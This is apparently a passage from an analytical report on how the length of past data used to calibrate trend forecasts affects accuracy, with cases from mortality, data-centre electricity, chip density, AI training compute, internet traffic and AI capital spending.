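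But two of the ten projections rest on unusual assumptions, such as an accelerating fall in death rates. Without those two, the published projections differ by only 2.0 years for women and 3.0 for men. So using the same window of past data did not narrow the remaining spread for women.

### Should the window be as long as the forecast?

Demographers have several rules for how many years of past data to use. Booth, Maindonald and Smith say the convention is to use long trends for long forecasts and short trends for short ones. They add that a forecast should probably cover no more years than the past data does, which would limit theirs to 32 years, though they ran it for 51 to illustrate the method. Lee and Carter argued that the length hardly matters as long as it exceeds about 20 years. Others start their data in 1950.

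National statistical offices don't follow the convention consistently. These are some of the periods that Stoeldraijer and colleagues listed in 2013:

| Country | Years of data | Years forecast | Forecast as a multiple of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 20 | 91 | 4.6 |
| Sweden | 13 | 48 | 3.7 |
| France | 15 | 54 | 3.6 |
| Netherlands | 40 | 51 | 1.3 |
| United Kingdom | 109 | 76 | 0.7 |
| Poland | 56 | 28 | 0.5 |

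Some offices also use information other than past data, such as expert opinion or a long-run target. Denmark chose a short window of past data because progress among women there had been uneven.

Some theory supports matching the forecast horizon to the length of the data window. By the same error formula, keeping the horizon within the window limits the typical error to about 1.4 times what it would be if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. This is a reason not to forecast too far ahead from a short record, but it doesn't justify adding data from before a structural break just to make a long forecast seem better supported.

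The ten-country test gives the rules little support, at least for forecasts of up to fifteen years. Seventeen of the twenty short windows contained fewer than 20 yearly values, and they still did well. Four were shorter than the forecast period, and in all four the short-window method had a smaller error than the one starting in 1950, though in two cases by only 0.01 or 0.02 years. For the fifty-year forecasts that pension planners need, following the rules is still a precaution.

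### Why the same mistake costs more in data centres

In both fields, the recent trend gave the better forecast when the latest change lasted. The fall in old-age mortality after 1970 continued through the test period, while the plateau in data-centre electricity use ended soon after researchers documented it. Bohk-Ewald and Rau (2017), in *Probabilistic mortality forecasting with varying age-specific survival improvements*, say more generally that mortality extrapolations can be quite precise as long as there is no turning point.

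The choice of window mattered much more for data-centre electricity than for mortality. When mortality forecasts started from observed rates, all three windows gave death rates that were off by 17 to 20 percent at a typical age after an average of eight years. Life expectancy was off by less than a year because errors at different ages partly cancelled out. For data-centre electricity, the wrong window gave forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two over seven or eight years. General mortality combines many ages and causes of death, and few events change them all at once. Data-centre electricity depends on how fast demand grows relative to efficiency, and a change in either can turn flat consumption into rapid growth within a few years.

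Demographers can also use longer periods of past data more safely, because governments have registered deaths in much the same way for a century. Extending the data-centre electricity series back to 2000 means combining estimates that different researchers made with different models, and some of the apparent slowdown after 2005 may come from the change of source.

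## How have projections of AI training compute fared?

Forecasts of training compute follow a tradition that began with computer chips. Gordon Moore, research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, taking the number from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975.

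Moore's record began with the first silicon oxide transistor in 1959, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015), so it covered only about six years. EEJournal counts five data points in it. Moore wrote that the rate was "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term, and later said he had "blindly extrapolated" it.

Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of about two. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, which says he used only four years of data, counts nine doublings over the ten years instead of the ten he forecast. He could have expected a larger error. With the year-to-year noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated for transistor prices, a ten-year forecast based on five yearly changes is typically off by a factor of 3.7.

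By 1975 Moore had sixteen years of data showing fast growth throughout, but he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. The Computer History Museum's *1965* explains that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. In the passage that WikiChip quotes, he expected the slower rate to arrive by the end of the decade, so he was predicting a structural break. Doubling has since taken 21 months on average, which gives about 50-fold growth in ten years. Moore's new forecast implied 32-fold growth, and the old yearly doubling about 1,000-fold. Moore corrected the old trend by using his knowledge of how engineers made chips, which more years of past data would not have given him.

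### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's "AI and Compute", published in May 2018, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. An addendum reported that compute had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

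The steep slope depended on only a few models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, count 15 systems in the original analysis, and the first and last nearly determine the slope. Compute grew 300,000-fold between them, which is about 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.3 months.

The individual estimates were also rough. OpenAI aimed to get each one right within a factor of two or three, but one of the largest was much less certain. OpenAI had training details for one version of Google's translation system and knew that the production version had used far more data. It estimated that the production version had used 10 to 100 times as much compute, and multiplied the first version's compute by 32, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

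OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth in training compute would last, but it thought the growth could continue for several more years. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected it to continue for another five years.

#### What the trend would have cost

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford this growth. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing tenfold a year, but the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the cost would rise from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero to $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and to 1 percent of US GDP in five or six years. Much cheaper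 specialised chips might extend the trend by three or four years, so Carey concluded that it could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, training a single model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. The brief also estimated that by the end of 2025 one model would need every graphics processor in every data centre for three years. With ten times as many processors as the brief assumed, the trend could continue for only another year.

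Both analyses were right to reject the 3.4-month trend as a long-range forecast. But an upper limit on growth is little help in predicting the actual rate below it. The CSET brief predicted that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. It estimated that training a hypothetical GPT-4, a hundred times bigger than OpenAI's language model GPT-3, would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.9×10^25 FLOP. Google's Gemini Ultra exceeded that in 2023, using about 5×10^25 FLOP.

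### How one model produced both a boom and a stall

Training compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months well before funding ran out. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, added large models released since OpenAI's post and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. GPT-3, from 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A model on OpenAI's trend line would have needed roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3.

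Lyzhov's estimate also came from a short window, but AlphaGo Zero distorted it in the opposite direction. The program used far more compute than other models of its time. It came at the end of OpenAI's data, which made growth look faster and helped produce a doubling time of 3.4 months. Lyzhov's comparison started with it, so there seemed to be hardly any growth afterwards, which helped produce a doubling time of more than two years.

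Sevilla and colleagues avoided much of this problem by compiling a larger set of 123 notable models released over a longer period, from 1952 to 2022. They fitted separate lines to different periods and estimated uncertainty intervals by repeatedly resampling the models and refitting the lines.

| Period | Models included | Number | Doubling time in months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) |
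| 2010–2022 | All | 98 | 5.6 (5.0–6.2) |
| September 2012–December 2017 | All | 31 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2) |
| September 2015–December 2017 | Unusually large | 7 | 3.0 (2.1–3.5) |
| December 2017–February 2022 | Unusually large | 15 | 8.7 (5.4–14.6) |

The third row covers almost the same period as OpenAI's analysis with twice as many models, yet the doubling time hardly changed, going from 3.4 to 3.7 months. Extending the period to early 2022 raised it to 5.7 months. Lengthening the period therefore changed the estimate much more than adding models within the shorter one. The interval in the third row already includes 5.7 months, so a forecaster who considered the whole interval would have allowed for much slower growth.

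The seven unusually large models are a worse case. A straight line explains 95 percent of the variation in their compute, and the interval for their doubling time is only 2.1 to 3.5 months. Over the next four years, the compute of models in the same category doubled every 8.7 months.

Sevilla and colleagues prefer to describe these large models as a separate trend that began in late 2015, when companies started spending much more on flagship projects. But they first picked the models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that separated them from the rest. They acknowledge that the data allow other interpretations, including a single trend that slowed after 2017. Their main result, a doubling time of 5.6 months from 2010 to 2022, is the same with or without the unusually large models.

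The start date is also fairly secure. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 because by then researchers commonly trained large models on graphics processors, and many-layered networks were beginning to win competitions. These reasons don't depend on how fast compute grew afterwards. Starting in 2012, the more usual date for the beginning of deep learning, changes the doubling time by only 0.1 months.

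### Extending the trends to 2025

If training compute had kept growing at OpenAI's rate after AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, a training run in July 2025 would have used about 10^31.4 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released that month, took about 10^26.7 FLOP, so the extended trend is more than 50,000 times too high.

Much of this error comes from starting the projection at an outlier. The next table instead starts from GPT-3 (mid-2020, about 10^23.4 FLOP) and projects training compute over the five years to Grok 4 at five different growth rates.

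| Calibration window | Doubling time | Projection for mid-2025 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2018, OpenAI | 3.4 months | 10^28.7 | 100 times too high |
| 2018–2020, Lyzhov | More than 24 months | Below 10^24.2 | More than 300 times too low |
| 1952–2020, first and last values only | 13 months | 10^24.8 | 85 times too low |
| 2010–2022, all models | 5.6 months | 10^26.6 | 1.2 times too low |
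| 2015–2022, unusually large models | 9.9 months | 10^25.2 | 30 times too low |

Of the projections based on two short windows of data, one was too high and the other too low. The projection based on the longest window, 68 years, was also wrong. Most of those years came before deep learning, when compute grew only about 50 percent a year. By the break-even rule, the change around 2010 was so large that the older data added far more error than it removed.

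The projection based on the deep-learning window was much more accurate, but it isn't a clean backtest because the window includes models up to early 2022, which a forecaster in 2020 didn't have. The result also depends on the starting point. At the same growth rate, a projection from AlphaGo Zero would have been about 30 times too high, because AlphaGo Zero's lead in training compute over other models was largely temporary.

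### Epoch's 2022 projection

Later in 2022, Epoch AI published a projection that used data from both eras. It assumed that compute would keep growing at the deep-learning rate for some years and then slow towards the rate of earlier decades.

Epoch first estimated the two growth rates. For the faster one, it fitted a regression line to the models since 2010, which gave a doubling time of about six months. There were too few older models to measure the slower rate precisely, so Epoch averaged the fitted growth rate before 2010 with the rate that doubles compute every 20 months.

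Epoch then chose a date for the slowdown. It repeated Carey's affordability calculation with the lower growth rate and got three scenarios, in which fast growth could continue for about 8, 12 or 18 more years. It used its own judgement to weight them at 75, 20 and 5 percent. The weighted average is about nine years, which puts the slowdown around 2031.

Next, Epoch blended the two rates. If g_fast and g_slow are the growth rates and R is the date of the slowdown, the growth rate for year t is

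g = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w), where w = exp(−(t−2022)² / (2(R−2022)²))

The weight w is 1 in 2022 and falls gradually towards zero, so growth slows without a sudden break. (Epoch describes the weight as one half at the slowdown date, but this formula gives 0.61.)

Finally, Epoch ran 10,000 simulations. Each one drew a new slowdown date and re-estimated the two growth rates from a random resample of the models. The median for 2025 was 10^25.90 FLOP, with a range of 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. Epoch called these results projections, not predictions, because they showed only what past trends would imply.

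#### Was the 2025 figure right?

Compared directly with Grok 4, the 2025 projection was about six times too low, and the top of its range was too low by a factor of 3.6. But the projection probably refers to the start of the year. Epoch also compared its projections with six estimates of the compute that human-level AI might need. In the table's 2030 row, compute has passed none of these estimates, but in the accompanying text it passes the first in August 2030. The two are consistent only if each row describes the early part of its year.

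At the start of 2025, the largest known model was still Gemini Ultra, at about 10^25.7 FLOP, according to Epoch data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The projection was about 1.6 times this value, which was well within the projected range. By April, two publicly available models were above 10^26 FLOP. Interpolating between the projection's figures for 2025 and 2030 gives a median of 10^26.2 FLOP for mid-2025, with an upper limit of about 10^26.5. Grok 4's training compute was about three times that median and 1.7 times the upper limit.

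Gemini Ultra and Grok 4 were the largest models of their time, so comparing them with the projection would be unfair if it described an average model. Epoch labels its figures as compute for the largest model, and the numbers agree with that label. The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted through all models since 2010 ends at about 10^22.8 in early 2022. Three years of growth would have taken it to only 10^24.7 by 2025, less than a tenth of Epoch's figure. The projection must therefore have started near the level of the largest models, but its growth rate came from models of all sizes. This made the projection more accurate, because the unusually large models had been growing more slowly, and extending their trend would have given a figure about five times too low for the start of 2025.

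The range was also too narrow in one respect, because the simulations varied the growth rates and the slowdown date but added no random shocks to future compute. Under the random-walk formula, such shocks would account for about 80 percent of the expected squared error in a three-year forecast from twelve years of data. The range extended further below the median than above it because a slowdown could only lower the projection.

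Blending the two eras has hardly affected the score so far. If the slowdown date is 2030, the fast growth rate still has a weight of 93 percent in 2025. The test therefore supports the 2010–2022 trend over a short forecast horizon, but it provides almost no evidence about whether growth will return to the older rate.

### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, often called "Bio Anchors", forecast when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. She used biological comparisons, such as the processing done by a human brain, to estimate how much compute this would take, and then projected how much would be available each year. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

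According to *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), her projection of available compute assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, that spending on one training run could rise to 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Multiplying these three factors gives effective compute, which counts a more efficient algorithm as equivalent to more hardware.

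Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these assumptions with later estimates from Epoch. Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch's estimates imply 10.7-fold. The gap compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years.

Cotra's forecasts for hardware prices and spending were fairly close. Part of the gap arose because she left out the trend towards longer training runs, but about three quarters of it, on a logarithmic scale, comes from algorithms. She assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch's estimate is 200 percent.

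Her main source for that assumption was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019. They measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet and found that the amount halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on the broader abilities of transformative AI would be slower, so she used a longer halving time. She wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

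The estimates in her discussion and in the later review differ widely:

| Estimate | Halving time of compute needed | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition at AlexNet's level, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Software for mixed integer programs, 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Six fields of computing, Grace (2013) | 13–36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | 24–36 months | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
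| Epoch's estimate, cited in the 2026 review | 7.6 months | 3.0-fold |

Over ten years, algorithms become about 14 times as efficient if efficiency grows 1.3-fold a year, and about 59,000 times as efficient if it grows threefold a year. Astral Codex Ten adds that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between tasks. Progress tends to be slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simplest improvements, and matching AlexNet's performance had become an easy task.

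A longer calibration window would probably not have corrected Cotra's estimate. The 21-year record for mixed integer programs shows a rate much closer to the image-recognition rate than to Epoch's. The larger problem was that her data measured progress on an old, narrow task, while her forecast concerned the most advanced models. Her downward adjustment made the error worse. Using the image-recognition rate unchanged would have removed about 30 percent of the gap in algorithmic progress.

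A 2025 reassessment put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which moved its date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities, from 2043 to 2030. Those numbers came from data for 2020–2025 and projections of what AI companies planned to do next. They describe recent growth in effective compute much better than Cotra's did, but it is too early to tell whether the new date is right.

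The original forecast was also too confident. According to Astral Codex Ten, it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider typical. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. A range of growth rates would have shown how much the final date depended on them.

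### Forecasting the number of large models

Kumar and Manning used more recent compute data to forecast how many models would exceed the thresholds that governments use to decide which systems to regulate. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90 percent intervals).

One forecast used 296 models from 2017–2023, but it depends on quantities that have only one value per year. One of these is the largest model's share of each year's total training compute. The forecasters excluded the 2018 share of 78 percent as an outlier, and in the years they relied on, the share ranged from about 10 to 46 percent. They acknowledge that they often had only six data points to calibrate an interval.

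Growth in total compute was also uncertain. The historical data gave 6.3-fold growth a year, while a separate forecast based on chip production and data-centre construction gave 3.4-fold. Over four years, the higher rate would result in about 12 times as much compute as the lower one. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times as much weight and used a median of 4.1-fold growth a year, though they describe the weighting as subjective.

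Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and the 90 percent intervals contained all 24 observed values. They call this considerable evidence that future intervals will work too. But they had used data from the same years to set the method's inputs, so the test shows mainly that the method can reproduce its own calibration period. The method also put the number of AI models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 at 23, close to the 24 in Epoch's data, although they had fixed the size of the largest 2024 model at its actual value.

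### Recent growth

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, a figure Kumar and Manning cite. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 fits this estimate, at about 4.6-fold a year. More recent figures describe the supply of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, also from Epoch AI, reports that the electrical power of the computers OpenAI uses has tripled annually. Their computing capacity has probably grown faster, since newer chips do more work per watt.

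These figures can't replace estimates for individual models, because the hardware also runs finished models for customers and developers can change the share they use for training. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models released in 2026, so it isn't clear whether growth in the largest training runs has slowed along with growth in hardware. Epoch's 2022 projection has a median of 10^28.67 FLOP for the start of 2030. To reach that from Grok 4, the largest run would need to grow about 2.7-fold a year, close to the recent growth in hardware capacity. If the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, they will be about ten times larger than the projected median by then.

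## How far can a few years of AI investment be extrapolated?

In the late 1990s, telecom companies and their investors widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* traced the belief to a short spurt in 1995 and 1996. Traffic only about doubled each year before and after that.

Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), in *Growth of the Internet*, estimated the traffic on American internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect smaller networks:

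| December | Terabytes a month | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0-fold |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 1.9- to 2.2-fold |

At the end of 1996, a forecaster who extended the last two years of growth would have expected internet traffic of 12.7 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, about 500 times too much. Using all the data since 1990 would have cut the error to a factor of about seven. The best forecast, 24,000 terabytes a month, would have applied the 1990–1994 growth rate to the 1996 level, because the spurt of 1995–1996 permanently raised traffic without changing how fast it grew afterwards. Nobody could have been sure of that in December 1996, but Coffman and Odlyzko reported the slowdown in early 1998, using data up to the end of 1997.

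The claim survived for years after that, partly because most network operators kept their traffic figures private. People also confused traffic with capacity. Odlyzko (2010) later explained on a mailing list for network operators that executives at UUNet, which ran the largest backbone, were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Doubling every three months for six years multiplies the starting amount by almost 17 million. Odlyzko calculated that this would have meant about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for each of 500 million users. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second.

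### From traffic to telecom investment

Companies used the growth claim to justify building more network capacity. In 2000 the head of Level 3, a network company, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of fibre in the United States could not meet demand. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* estimates that American long-distance fibre capacity grew about 500-fold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while demand grew about fourfold. Capacity grew so much because companies increased the miles of fibre fivefold and new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much data.

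Part of the mistake was to apply the internet's growth rate to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10 percent of long-distance bandwidth. Telephone calls used 45 percent and were growing by 10 percent a year. Private data lines and similar services used the other 45 percent and were growing by 40 percent a year. Extending those two rates for four years, with internet traffic doubling yearly, gives total growth of 4.0-fold, which matches the actual growth.

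McCarthy (2004), in *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, worked out how much profit growth telephone companies must have expected. They invested an average of 18 percent of their existing capital each year from 1970 to 1996, but almost 33 percent in 2000. To justify the increase, their real profits would have had to grow by 8.7 to 10.1 percent a year, compared with 3.5 percent before the surge. Businesses' spending on communications equipment then fell sharply in 2001.

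The traffic claim was only one cause of the boom. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that the episode makes sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very uncertain.

### Six yearly totals

O'Neill and colleagues fitted their trend in private generative AI investment to only six yearly totals. The table extends both ends of that trend's 95 percent confidence interval five years forward, along with their estimate for all private AI investment.

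| Series | Doubling time | Yearly factor | $1 billion in 2024 becomes, by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, fast end | 7.9 months | 2.9 | $193 billion |
| Generative AI, central estimate | 11.3 months | 2.1 | $40 billion |
| Generative AI, slow end | 20.1 months | 1.5 | $8 billion |
| All AI, central estimate | 27.1 months | 1.4 | $4.6 billion |

The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 24 after five years. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because a regression on six yearly values understates the standard error by a factor of about 2.6 if shocks are permanent. An interval widened by that factor would include zero growth.

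### Capital spending and revenue

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta publish their capital spending (capex), which mostly records money actually spent but also covers things other than AI.

| Period | Combined capex | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | Implied by a later comparison |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | Company results |
| First nine months of 2026 | $497–515 billion | Unaudited quarterly results, two counts |
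| All of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company plans in October |

The 2024 figure follows from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which reports that the companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024. The 2025 figure comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which gave the plans as they stood after first-quarter results. For the first nine months of 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* counts over $515 billion, while *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish news report, counts $497 billion.

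Growth rates measured over less than a year vary widely. Spending in the third quarter was 84 percent higher than a year earlier and 22 percent higher than in the second quarter, which would compound to about 120 percent a year. But the October plans leave $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third.

Revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are weaker evidence because most are unaudited run rates, which scale revenue from a short recent period up to a full year.

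- **OpenAI:** Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) gives more than $20 billion for 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In August 2026 The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* gave more than $40 billion. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources for a figure near $70 billion.
- **Anthropic:** Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on one unnamed source for a figure above $65 billion at the end of July.

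Taken literally, the last two OpenAI figures would mean that revenue grew about 75 percent in under seven weeks, a rate of more than 70-fold a year. The two reports more likely use different definitions of revenue or information from different dates. A growth rate fitted to such figures could mainly reflect these differences.

### One year, three years and ten years

Fitzgerald's figures allow a rough estimate of the long-run growth rate of the four companies' capex, though no single source here gives their capex for each of the past ten years. The companies have spent just over $2 trillion in their whole history. Subtracting the spending since the start of 2025 leaves about $1.08 trillion by the end of 2024. If spending grows by a constant factor f each year, the latest year makes up a share 1 − 1/f of everything spent so far. In 2024 that share was $250 billion out of $1,075 billion, or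 23 percent, which gives f = 1.3. Including the faster growth of 2025 and 2026 raises the ten-year average to about 1.38.

The table shows how investment would grow at three rates from $730 billion in 2026, the middle of the October plans. The last column is based on an assumed US GDP of $32 trillion in 2026, growing by 5 percent a year, including inflation.

| Calibration window | Yearly factor | 2027 | 2030 | Share of US GDP in 2030 |
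|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yearly change, 2025–2026 | 1.78 | $1.3 trillion | $7.3 trillion | 19% |
| Three yearly values, 2024–2026 | 1.71 | $1.2 trillion | $6.2 trillion | 16% |
| About ten years to 2026 (estimated) | 1.38 | $1.0 trillion | $2.6 trillion | 7% |

For 2027 the highest projection is only 30 percent above the lowest. By 2030 it is almost three times as high.

Extrapolating from the two short windows also gives implausible totals for 2030. In 2000, near the peak of the earlier boom, all American businesses spent 9.7 percent of GDP on equipment and software, according to McCarthy's figures. The extrapolations imply that four companies alone would spend well over that share in 2030. The comparison is loose, since the four companies also build data centres abroad and their capex includes buildings, but it makes another four years of growth at the recent rate look very unlikely.

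A forecaster could therefore add a ceiling. If capex cannot exceed 5 percent of US GDP, the two short-window projections reach the limit in 2028 and the ten-year projection reaches it in 2029. All three then give about $1.9 trillion for 2030, so the length of the window hardly matters. But the forecast now depends heavily on the ceiling, and the capex record does not show which ceiling is right. A limit of 3 percent would give $1.2 trillion, and a limit of 10 percent would allow up to $3.9 trillion.

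#### The limit from cash flow

The companies will run short of their own cash well before their spending reaches 5 percent of GDP. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion, almost exactly the capex figure in the Turkish report. In the same months of 2025, they brought in $402 billion and spent $257 billion on capex. So cash flow grew by 24 percent while capex grew by 93 percent.

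If capex could grow only as fast as cash flow from now on, at 24 percent a year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in 2030. But that rate is based on a single year of growth, and companies can also fund capex by borrowing or selling shares. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion that quarter and raised another $12.4 billion by selling shares.

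Analysts expect the borrowing to continue. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that large cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, leaving their cash flow about $163 billion negative. Outside financing lets companies spend more than their cash flow would allow, but only as long as lenders and shareholders remain willing to fund growth.

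### Epoch's lead-time argument

Epoch AI has proposed a different reason to expect a slowdown, in an article that uses spending figures up to mid-2025. Investors are unsure how much AI will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see what each step earns before paying for the next. Larger steps take longer to build, so investors have to wait longer to see what they earn.

The lead time is the time between planning a project and putting the resulting AI model into use. Epoch's estimates depend on what a lab has to build or buy:

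| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting processors | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying processors | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

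Investment rises 10,000-fold from the first row to the last, while the lead time rises by four to five years, so Epoch adds about a year for every tenfold increase in investment.

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years, around 2030. The increase is less than 100-fold, so adding one year for each tenfold increase would delay the date by less than two years. But the delays accumulate in Epoch's projection, moving the date to around 2035.

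Epoch based its starting growth rate on a single yearly change, from roughly $6 billion of compute spending in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If the true rate were 1.8-fold a year, the stock would not reach $1 trillion until about 2032, even with no extra delay. The size of the delay is also uncertain. Later in the article, Epoch writes as though its main estimate were eight months per tenfold increase, but accepts that four months is plausible.

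Epoch also gives reasons why the slowdown might be weaker. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while similar projects usually take one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and better tests of AI's economic value might let investors decide sooner. The predicted slowdown is in a lab's total compute, so the largest training runs could keep growing fast for another year or two if labs used a larger share of their compute for training.

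#### Spending since the article

Combined capex has not slowed. It grew by about 64 percent in 2025 and will grow by about 78 percent in 2026 if the companies meet their plans. The companies also committed hundreds of billions of dollars before most of the data centres they had already paid for could have shown a return, which is hard to reconcile with cautious, step-by-step investment.

This is still a weak test. In a simple version of the model, with one extra year per tenfold increase, OpenAI's compute would grow 1.8-fold in the first year instead of 2.2-fold. Capex by four other companies can't be used to tell which rate is right. Epoch later estimated that the electrical power of OpenAI's computers has tripled annually, which suggests growth there has stayed fast, but power is not the same as investment.

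There are signs of the physical limits Epoch described. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 capex from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. In July 2026 the chip maker TSMC said a shortage of advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, was limiting its customers' growth. The largest delays in the model come when labs need new chip factories, at around $300 billion of compute each, so it may take several more years of spending data to settle the question.

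### Forecasts that were too low

So far, forecasters who expected AI spending to return to normal growth have made the larger errors. At the end of 2025, extending the latest yearly change would have given capex of $672 billion for 2026, about 8 percent below the companies' October plans. Extending the growth rate of roughly 30 percent up to 2024 would have given $533 billion, 27 percent below those plans.

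Professional forecasters made similar errors. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) reviewed forecasts from the start of the generative AI boom. The table compares several of them with later figures and also lists the companies' own plans.

| Forecast made in | Subject | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Memory-chip sales in 2024 | $130 billion | $165 billion (27% higher) |
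| January 2024 | All chip sales in 2024 | $645 billion | $631 billion (2% lower) |
| January 2024 | All chip sales in 2025 | $718 billion | $796 billion (11% higher) |
| May 2024 | World data-centre capex in 2027 | $500 billion | $1.18 trillion for seven companies (current model) |
| January 2026 | Capex of the four companies in 2026 | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion (October plans) |

Only the first three rows compare a forecast with an outcome. Bajarin points out that a newer forecast shows only that expectations have changed, and that it takes an outcome to prove the old forecast wrong. But the data-centre forecast already looks far too low, since the four companies spent about $500 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

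A forecast from June 2023 shows how these errors arose. It put sales of chips for AI computing at $43 billion in 2023 and $125 billion in 2027, growth of about 31 percent a year. Nvidia's data-centre business had sales of $75 billion in a single quarter of its 2027 financial year, although that figure includes networking equipment and complete systems. The forecasters had counted the large models that companies were likely to build and the chips needed to build them, but missed how much computing customers would need to use the finished models. A longer record of chip sales would not have shown that demand, because there was hardly any before 2023.

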